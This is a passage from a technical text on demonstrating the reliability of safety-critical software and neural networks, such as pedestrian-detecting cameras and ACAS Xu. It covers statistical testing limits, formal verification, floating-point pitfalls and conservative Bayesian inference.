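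An assessor who began with more favourable beliefs would reach a more favourable conclusion. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, and will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in those odds before testing. A good record with earlier products seldom justifies such a belief. If a company's development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short, even if it closely resembles the old ones. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) lets an assessor with well-founded prior confidence draw a stronger conclusion from a test, but that confidence has to come from other evidence.

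Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion by calculating how long testers would wait to see a failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with a single copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They think test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems. One failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

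A possible shortcut is to use a reliability growth model, which estimates how reliable a program has become by extrapolating from its record of failures and repairs. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.00077 after six. A system that processes ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to meet the mission target. If the trend continued perfectly, testers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, but they would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd to appear. Across the experiment's six programs, the projected wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

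Accelerated testing helps some systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test shrinks from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli doubt that this will help much in practice, because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, slower systems usually need longer for each input, and someone has to check that every answer is correct. Accelerated testing is more promising for a camera's pfd, since replaying recorded encounters with pedestrians takes far less time than driving until they occur.

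### How many miles a driverless car would need

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same mathematics to road tests. They treated each mile as a demand and took the human fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the limit. Under the zero-failure formula, showing that a fleet meets this limit at 95 percent confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. The later American rate of 1.02 is lower, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles.

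This minimum applies to a fleet that never kills anyone. A real fleet will have fatal crashes, and its makers will want to show that it is safer than human drivers. If the fleet's true fatality rate is 20 percent lower, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it must drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the difference at 95 percent confidence. An 80 percent chance requires 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same 100 cars. The requirement grows steeply as the two rates get closer, and demonstrating a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

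Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury is enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the reported human rate of 77 per 100 million miles. For reported crashes, 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough. The human rates are less certain here, however, because one study that Kalra and Paddock cite suggests that injuries are underreported by 25 percent and crashes by 60 percent. If developers record every scrape, their fleet may look worse than human drivers who don't report theirs. A low injury rate also doesn't establish a low fatality rate unless developers can show that the two are correlated for automated cars as they are for human drivers.

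*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises these calculations, and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo, for using a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which come from the binomial formula, and it matters little for the 5 billion, in which the expected number of deaths is 43. But for a fleet 90 percent safer than human drivers, the Gaussian formula behind the 5 billion gives only 31 million miles, in which the expected number of deaths is 0.03. This distance is too short, since even a record with no deaths would have to be nearly nine times as long. Correcting the error makes road testing look even less practical for very safe fleets.

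The benchmark also has to match the ODD. Kalra and Paddock compare fully autonomous cars with human driving on all roads, in all weather. A fleet that avoids snow and motorways should be compared with people who drive on the same streets in the same conditions, whose fatality rate may be quite different from the overall rate. Commercial fleets such as Waymo's can accumulate miles much faster than 100 test cars, but they do so after deployment, when other road users already bear the risk that the test was supposed to measure.

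### The conditions for a valid test

All these numbers hold only if the tests are valid. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this requirement very demanding even for a pfd of 1 in 1,000, where running enough tests is feasible.

Engineers have to draw the tests at random from the true operational profile. For a reactor's shutdown system, they can at least describe the inputs as a handful of temperatures and pressures. Nobody can write down a probability distribution over images, so engineers sample by recording what test cars encounter, and the sample depends on where and when those cars drive. The drivers who went home at ten in the evening missed the road workers for this reason. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, so if a camera passes in Phoenix, engineers still have to test it again for Oslo.

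A kind of encounter that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the profile has a 63 percent chance of not appearing among 4,603 random encounters. If the camera failed in every such encounter, that would add 0.0001 to its pfd. The addition would matter little to a claim of 1 in 1,000, but it is 100 times the entire pfd allowed by a claim of one in a million. Engineers can stage rare encounters on a track and weight the results by how often those encounters occur in use, but then the claim depends on the weights. If people in reflective jackets make up 10 percent of night-time encounters instead of the assumed 2 percent, they contribute five times as much to the miss rate as the engineers calculated.

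A simulator makes large numbers affordable. If a computer needs one second per encounter, 1,000 computers can run 4.6 billion encounters in 53 days. The difficulty is that the simulated images may lack something that matters. Let q be the fraction of real encounters with a feature that the simulator does not reproduce, such as the glare of headlights from a wet reflective strip. The camera might fail in all of them, so the most that engineers can conclude is

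real pfd ≤ simulated pfd + q.

This assumes the simulator is accurate for everything else. If q is 1 in 100,000, not even a trillion failure-free simulated runs can support a claimed failure probability of one in a million. To show that q is below one in a million, engineers would need to compare the simulation with millions of real encounters.

Testing also needs a test oracle, which is a person or program that decides whether each output was correct. For images, the oracle is usually a person who marks the pedestrians. At ten seconds per image, marking 4.6 million images would take about 12,800 hours. If the annotator overlooks a random tenth of the camera's misses, the engineers can compensate with 11 percent more tests. But annotators and cameras may well overlook the same people, such as someone in dark clothes beside an unlit wall. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect for two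 programs written by different teams for the same task. When one program fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. If the annotator overlooks every person the camera misses, the camera will pass any test, however long. A simulator avoids this problem because it records where it places each pedestrian.

The zero-failure formula also assumes that demands are independent. Successive frames of the same person are not, so engineers should count encounters rather than frames. But 4,603 encounters on one route during one dry week are not independent either. Salako and Zhao accept the assumption where demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. These conditions fit an emergency shutdown system better than a car in traffic. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments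 Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even slight correlation can matter a great deal.

Finally, the system must stay as it was during the test. Retraining breaks this condition. Changes that leave the weights alone can also break it, such as a new lens, an update to the image-preparation software, or data that build up in memory over weeks of running. Engineers can test a retrained network on stored recordings, as they did with version 7 of the braking network, but only if nobody has used those recordings to train it or to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries 100 versions, each with a pfd of exactly 0.001, and gives each a separate test of 4,603 encounters. The chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. If the team then reports only that version, the stated 99 percent confidence is not valid.

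### Testing to find faults and testing to measure reliability

Most testing is debug testing, in which engineers look for faults to remove and choose the inputs they think most likely to cause a failure. In assessment testing, they estimate how often the system will fail in use, so they must sample inputs from the operational profile, including thousands of easy ones.

Failure rates from debug testing are poor evidence of reliability, because the testers deliberately change how often each kind of input appears. The braking camera missed 80 percent of the dummies in reflective jackets, but such jackets add only 1.6 percentage points to its miss rate for adults at night. Someone who read the 80 percent as a pfd would reject the camera for the wrong reason. It would be more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and apply the zero-failure formula to a camera that then passes 5,000 difficult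 tests. Those tests do not meet the formula's conditions, because the testers chose the difficulties they could think of.

Software that passes hard tests may still fail easy ones. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will also hold the normal load, because load is a known source of stress and its effect is continuous. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software usually has neither a known source of stress nor a continuous response to it, since it fails on particular combinations of inputs and not simply under heavy use. They therefore regard stress testing of software as mainly a debugging aid. Passing hard tests is no better evidence that a neural network will handle easy cases, since its output can also change abruptly.

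A long list of repaired faults is also weak evidence. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later repairs improve reliability less and less. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A team could remove hundreds of those without any user noticing a difference. They also followed the testing of a command and control system, where the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure by the 40th failure and 70 times by the 130th.

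Assessment testing is an inefficient way to find faults because the system handles most of the test inputs easily. Engineers need to do both kinds of testing and record the results separately. They can look for faults and retrain the network as often as they like, but they can start counting failure-free encounters only after they stop changing the network and draw a fresh sample from the profile.

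## What formal verification of a neural network can show

Testing can only sample a network's inputs, and the failure rates that aircraft makers have to justify would need an impossibly large sample. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model or program satisfies a precisely stated property. It can cover every input in a region at once, including inputs that nobody will ever run. For a neural network N, an engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and asks a program called a verifier to prove that

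for every x in X, N(x) is in Y.

A verifier usually looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. The property is true if the verifier rules out every counterexample and false if it finds one, which anyone can confirm by running the network on that input. The verifier may also run out of time before doing either.

The property that engineers check most often is local robustness, which means that a network's output stays the same for all small changes to a given input. A network is locally robust at an input x₀, within a radius δ, if it gives the same label to every input x that satisfies

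|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ δ for every i,

where xᵢ is the i-th number in the input. In an image, these numbers are the brightness values of the pixels, usually on a scale from 0 to 255, and δ may be a single step on that scale. Even so, the set is enormous. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits.

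### Bounds and splits

Most verification methods assume a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each node forms a weighted sum z of the values in the layer before it and outputs max(0, z), so it passes on positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two such nodes whose outputs it adds together:

y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a).

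Here y is the distance between a and b, so it never exceeds 1. The task is to prove this automatically.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, layer by layer. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first node's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second node, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats the two nodes as independent even though they can never both be positive.

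Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both nodes gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, which completes the proof. Bounds are seldom this tight for larger networks, and even a small change can loosen them. If the second node computes max(0, a + b − 1) instead, the output still never exceeds 1, but the two lines now add up to a + 1/2, which proves only that the output is at most 1.5.

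Branch and bound tightens loose bounds by splitting the problem into cases. In the original network, the verifier can split on the sign of a − b. If a is at least b, the second node outputs 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first node outputs 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y is never more than 1.

The verifier needs one more split for the altered network. When a is less than b, the first node outputs 0 and the straight line limits the second to (a + b)/2, which is at most 1. When a is at least b, the bound is still 1.5, so the verifier splits this case again on the sign of a + b − 1. If a + b − 1 is positive, the output is (a − b) + (a + b − 1) = 2a − 1, and otherwise it is a − b, so the output is at most 1 either way.

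*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, since they cannot establish whether y stays below 1. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete, given enough time, because a ReLU network becomes a linear function once the verifier fixes the sign of every node's sum. A program that searches for counterexamples and reports the property as true when it finds none is complete but not sound.

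Verification is difficult because a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, one for each combination of signs of the ReLU inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The paper's algorithm, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the case splits in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It gives each node one variable for its weighted sum and another for its output, and allows the two to violate the ReLU relation temporarily during the search.

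Suppose an engineer uses Reluplex to check whether y can equal 0.5 in the original network. All the variables start at 0. Reluplex raises y to 0.5, and because y is the sum of the two nodes' outputs, it also raises the first output to 0.5. That output no longer matches its node's sum, a − b, which is still 0, so Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5 and then sets a to 0.5 to match. The second node's sum becomes −0.5, and its output correctly stays at 0. All the values are now consistent, so Reluplex has found a solution, a = 0.5 and b = 0, without splitting. If the engineer checks y = 1.5 instead, no series of repairs can succeed. Reluplex then splits on the sign of a sum and reaches a contradiction in each case, which proves that no input gives y = 1.5.

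### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

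These inputs have physical meanings, so engineers can write useful properties as inequalities. Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties. In two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead, they proved that none of the 42 networks they examined would advise "clear of conflict". Proving a property about distant, slow intruders for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and Reluplex timed out on the other four.

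A counterexample can reveal a mistake in either the network or the specification. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, one network was supposed to repeat that advisory or declare the aircraft clear of conflict, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder was distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. In this case the specification was wrong, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory and this behaviour turned out to be acceptable.

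The team also checked local robustness at five inputs. At one of them, Reluplex needed 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1. At another, it proved robustness within 0.025 but found a counterexample within 0.05.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. The annual VNN-COMP competition runs them on a common set of problems, with a time limit for each. The 2026 edition included 186 ACAS Xu problems, each with a limit of less than two minutes, and three tools solved all of them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, runs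 both on a graphics processor, and automatically adjusts the bounds to make them as tight as possible.

The table gives its results on seven of the 24 benchmarks in that track.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, small camera movements | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
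| TinyImageNet, 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved. These transformers use more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the benchmark's organisers had removed the images that a simple method could verify.

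The overall figure of 94 percent also depends on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of the problems involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. Without them, its score is 91 percent. Neither figure can be used to predict how often a verifier would succeed on a car's pedestrian detector.

The traffic-sign benchmark is closer to that application, and its results are discouraging. Two of its three networks classified more than 95 percent of German test signs correctly. The benchmark tests each network on three random images at five radii, from 1 to 15, which gives 45 robustness properties. No tool proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. α,β-CROWN did better on a cut-down object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels, where it proved 66 of 72 properties. Each of these required the detector to keep finding the same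 object with at least one of its boxes.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks tend to lose accuracy as the radius they are trained for grows. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network trained for a radius of 2 brightness steps labelled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove correct, robust behaviour for 66.0 percent. The corresponding figures for a radius of 8 steps were 57.2 and 35.5 percent, and both networks' error rates would be far too high for a car.

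Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one verdict that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and another tool made 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108 problems and made no such errors.

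A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample. The competition's organisers can run a network on a claimed counterexample, but they have no such check for a claim that none exists. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, and the next best tool reported 123. Any false proofs among them would probably go undetected in the competition, because the benchmark excludes images for which a standard attack finds a counterexample. To catch false proofs, some benchmarks use problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check. Until that is routine, a safety case that relies on a proof also needs evidence that the verifier is trustworthy.

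### What the proved property leaves out

The braking car's network must report a pedestrian in every image from the car's ODD that shows one within 20 metres. To verify that it does, an engineer would have to define X, the set of all such images, as a mathematical condition on brightness values. Nobody knows how to write that condition, and such a condition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. ACAS Xu doesn't have this problem because its inputs are already distances, angles and speeds.

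Local robustness does not need the missing definition because it starts from an image that a person has labelled. But it only compares the network's output on that image with its output on similar ones, so a network that reports an empty road for every image is perfectly robust. The engineer must separately check that the network's answer on the original image is correct. The proof then extends that answer only to images within the chosen radius.

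Another approach defines the images through a second network. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator turns a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Each property to be verified states that another network's estimate stays close to the true distance across a range of values for all five numbers. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. Such properties are closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but the proofs, like simulated tests, cover only pictures that the generator can produce.

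The sets of images in these proofs are also tiny compared with the variation on a road. The MetaRoom benchmark covers slight camera movements and rotations, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. If each proof covered that distance on either side of a camera position, an engineer would need 50,000 proofs to cover one metre of the approach to one motionless pedestrian. None of them would apply if the pedestrian put on a reflective jacket, because that would change many pixels by far more than one or two brightness steps. Engineers can weight local results by the operational profile to estimate a failure rate, but this again relies on sampling.

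### Rounding and hardware

A typical proof treats a network's weights and intermediate values as exact real numbers. The computer that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. It rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (1000 + 4) − 1000 as 0, because it rounds 1004 to 1000, but it calculates (1000 − 1000) + 4 as 4. Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and a parallel processor may change the order from one run to the next.

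Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point error can invalidate a robustness claim for an ordinary trained network. They searched for images close to the limit of what the verifier would accept, then found slightly different images, still within the permitted radius, that standard implementations of the network misclassified.

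Szász and colleagues constructed networks that behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. None of the verifiers they tested reliably detected the hidden behaviour. These were deliberate attacks, so they do not show that such failures are common in honestly trained networks. For honestly trained networks, engineers could require a proof with a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error, but a margin would not protect a manufacturer that buys a network from an untrustworthy supplier.

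A stronger remedy is to verify the calculation the car will actually perform. Szász and colleagues explain that bound propagation can give a valid guarantee if the hardware always performs operations in the same order and the verifier exactly matches the hardware's order, precision and rounding. Another option is to use fixed-point arithmetic, where engineers can bound the rounding error. Either way, a safety case has to identify the hardware and software the proof covers, and a new processor or library may require a new proof.

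### From a correct network to a safe aircraft

The ACAS Xu properties describe one advisory at one moment. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Closed-loop verification analyses the network together with the system it controls. Bak and Tran (2022) did this for the same 45 networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

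They first rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. Then they started from every possible near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states from which the networks' advisories would lead to the collision. If no such path reached back to a safe starting distance, the rounded system was safe. If one did, they replayed it on the original networks to see whether those failed too.

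The method usually found a failure of the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system told it to turn, and the turn brought it back into danger. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. When the advisory switched, the intruder was crossing the line directly behind the aircraft, and the numerical value of the angle to it jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the failure.

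The system was proved safe when the aircraft carrying it flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes, but it applies only to the rounded system. At 964 feet per second, the original networks led to a near-collision.

Random simulation would have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number developers had used in an earlier evaluation. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When one was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, only about one batch in 14 contained any. No simulation found a failure at speeds as extreme as those the backward search found. But the search does not show how often such encounters would happen in service, which depends on the operational profile.

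A similar analysis of the braking car would have to cover its speed, its brakes and the pedestrian's movements. The conventional code around the network can also be formally verified, but the analysis would still need to predict the image that the camera receives in every situation. Researchers have tried this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. They used a generator to produce the images from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. In VNN-COMP, several verifiers solved all 60 problems about the generator and steering network combined, proving in 59 that the steering command stayed within a specified range and finding a counterexample in the other. Engineers could use such ranges to analyse the aircraft's motion, but the conclusion would apply to the real taxiway only if the generator reproduced everything in the real images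 that affects the network.

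## Combining proofs, prior confidence and tests in one claim

A proof about a network's outputs and a run of successful tests each support only part of a safety claim. Engineers faced a similar problem long before neural networks, whenever they bought a component that they could not fully inspect. Suppose a nuclear plant needs a pressure transmitter, and every suitable model contains software. The supplier will show its development records and the fault reports from other customers, but not the source code. The plant's engineers can also test the instrument on a rig with thousands of pressure changes. They have to judge it as a gray box, using this partial information. Engineers call such products commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software or software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP). Bloomfield and Rushby note that their approach to AI components closely resembles the methods developed for these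 products.

Tests can provide most of the evidence when the target is modest. Salako and Zhao report that the target pfd at the Sizewell B nuclear plant was 1 in 1,000 for the software-based protection system and 1 in 10,000 for the hardwired system behind it. By the zero-failure formula, 99 percent confidence that the systems meet these targets requires about 4,600 and 46,000 successful demands, respectively.

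The value of the supplier's records is harder to judge. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that such records are often the only evidence offered for a low failure rate, yet there is no scientific basis for deriving a particular failure rate from a particular set of precautions. They suggest using the records instead to support the claim that the software has no faults that could violate its safety requirements. Software without such faults has a pfd of zero however long it runs, and keeps that pfd in a new plant provided that the range of demands and the correct responses stay the same.

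### What prior confidence adds to a test

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced, combines prior confidence that a system is fault-free with test results. Let t be the assessor's probability, before testing, that the system is fault-free, and let q be its probability of failure on demand if it does have faults. The system then passes n independent demands with probability t + (1 − t)(1 − q)^n, and n + m demands with probability t + (1 − t)(1 − q)^(n+m). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability that a system that has passed n demands will pass m more.

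Nobody knows q. If it is large, the test would almost certainly have exposed the faults. If it is tiny, the system will probably survive the next m demands anyway. The dangerous values lie in between, and CBI assumes the worst of them:

P(m more successes) ≥ minimum over q of [t + (1 − t)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [t + (1 − t)(1 − q)^n].

A faulty system could have any of many pfds, each with its own probability, but Strigini and Povyakalo prove that assuming a single value is always at least as pessimistic. If the possible pfds vary, a successful test makes the higher ones less plausible, so the systems that pass are better on average than those tested. This selection does not occur with a single value. The assessor therefore has to justify only t, not a whole distribution.

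Suppose t is 95 percent and the system has passed 1,000 demands. What is the chance that it survives another 10,000? The worst q is about 1 in 4,100. A system with that pfd has a 78 percent chance of passing the test and only a 7 percent chance of surviving all 11,000 demands. The bound is therefore

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.069) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.784) = 0.964.

The result depends only on the ratio of m to n, so the table applies to tests of any length. For comparison, the top row gives the prediction for an assessor who starts with no preference among the possible failure rates.

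| Prior probability of no faults | Next period a tenth as long as the test | Equally long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference among failure rates | 90.9% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.5% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 96.4% |

Over the longest period, most of the 96.4 percent comes from the assessor's initial 95 percent confidence. The test contributes more over short periods, where it reduces the chance of failure from as much as 5 percent to 0.2 percent.

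A prior that looks pessimistic can give a far more optimistic answer than CBI. An assessor might assume that if the system has faults, every pfd from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This seems cautious because the average faulty system would fail on half of its demands, but 1,000 successes would rule out nearly all of those systems. With t at 50 percent, this prior then gives a 99.9 percent chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands, while CBI guarantees only 59.5 percent.

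The value of t needs separate evidence. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, proposes using the record of earlier products from the same team. An assessor could also estimate how many faults the checks usually miss. Both approaches depend on knowing that some past product was free of faults, but an assessor can know at most that it ran for a long time without trouble. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule for track records, 95 percent confidence requires 18 predecessors, all fault-free. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an experiment to test whether following a standard justifies such confidence. They did not expect ordinary projects to provide the answer, because software of the required quality should show no faults after construction and no failures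 in operation.

### Bootstrapping through early deployment

Aircraft software may need to run for a billion hours over the life of a fleet, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose they accumulate 100,000 hours. With t at 95 percent, 10,000 hours of testing are enough for the 96.4 percent bound over that year. If the year passes without a failure, the makers have 110,000 hours of evidence, which supports the same bound for the next 1.1 million. This procedure, called bootstrapping, covers the billion hours in five steps.

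The chance of surviving the whole lifetime is at least t, because a fault-free system does not fail. Multiplying 96.4 percent by itself five times would be a mistake, because each step assumes a different worst-case value of q and one system cannot have them all.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence, but he adds that it exposes early users to more risk than later ones. They concede this but reply that the early risk is still tolerable, and that successful operation then shows the risk to be lower.

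A bound of 96.4 percent allows up to a 3.6 percent chance of failure in the first 100,000 hours. A system that just met the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would have a 0.01 percent chance over the same period. To lower the bound on the chance of failure to 0.01 percent with the same prior, the makers would need about 19 million failure-free hours before the first flight. That is far less than a billion hours but 1,900 times the proposed test. The objection has more force for cars, because many of the people at risk are pedestrians who did not choose to be early adopters.

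It can also be hard for the makers to recognise each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. To find out which, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulation. Salako and Muhammad also find that when a log records failures without their type, such as a missed hazard or a false alarm, the resulting claim can be dangerously optimistic even if the assessor tries to use the log conservatively.

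### When tests are correlated

CBI, as described so far, treats demands as independent. Salako and Zhao relax this with a model that has one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If the pfd is p, the probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n−1).

When λ equals p, the demands are independent and this reduces to (1 − p)^n. When λ is larger than p, failures come in clusters separated by long periods without failures. A camera with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 has a 1 percent chance of handling 4,603 independent encounters without a failure. If λ is 0.9, the chance is 63 percent. If λ is 1, the system either handles every demand or fails on every one, so a long test gives no more evidence than a single demand.

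An assessor who allows for this possibility can lose confidence as successes accumulate. Suppose the target is a pfd of at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor assigns 80 percent probability to the camera having a pfd of 1 in 100,000 and 19 percent to a pfd of 1 in 1,000, with independent encounters in both cases. The remaining 1 percent goes to a pfd of 1 in 1,000 with λ = 1. After 5,000 successes, the probability that the camera meets the target rises from 80 to 98.5 percent, because a camera with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and independent encounters would have failed by then. The probability then falls to 97 percent after 100,000 successes and 35 percent after 500,000. By that point, even a camera with a pfd of 1 in 100,000 should have failed about five times, so the assessor starts to suspect the test. The encounters may all have been easy, or the people checking the outputs may have overlooked failures.

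Salako and Zhao find the same rise and fall in a more general analysis. They consider three assessors with different priors, who each give a 5 percent probability to positive correlation. In the worst case consistent with those beliefs, all three eventually lose confidence in a target of 1 in 10,000. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens whenever the assessor's prior is continuous and allows any chance of positive correlation. Doubts about negative correlation, where one failure makes another less likely, have no visible effect.

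*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a related analysis that allows for failures during the test. In some cases, a system that never fails earns less confidence than one that fails occasionally. Among the three explanations above, for example, one isolated failure in 100,000 encounters rules out the camera with λ = 1, which would have kept failing, and leaves the good camera as almost the only explanation.

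Prior confidence in fault-freeness gives some protection. If the good camera in the example had a pfd of exactly zero, the assessor's confidence would level off at 98.8 percent, because no number of successes is surprising for a perfect system. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results consistent with this.

### After a failure and a repair

If the assessor's only prior belief is that the system may be fault-free, one failure invalidates the argument. The failure shows that the system has a fault, and the assessor stated no beliefs about faulty systems, so the worst-case chance of further success is zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage because it matches practice. When a supposedly perfect product fails, people withdraw it, find the fault and build a new argument for the repaired version.

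Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that, after a test failure and a repair, it can be more conservative to keep the whole record and assume the repair changed nothing than to discard the earlier demands and run the original test again. With a uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands to claim a 99 percent chance of surviving the next 46. If one demand fails and the record is kept, the total rises to 9,229. Restarting the test always requires fewer demands in total, even if the failure occurs on the last demand of the original test.

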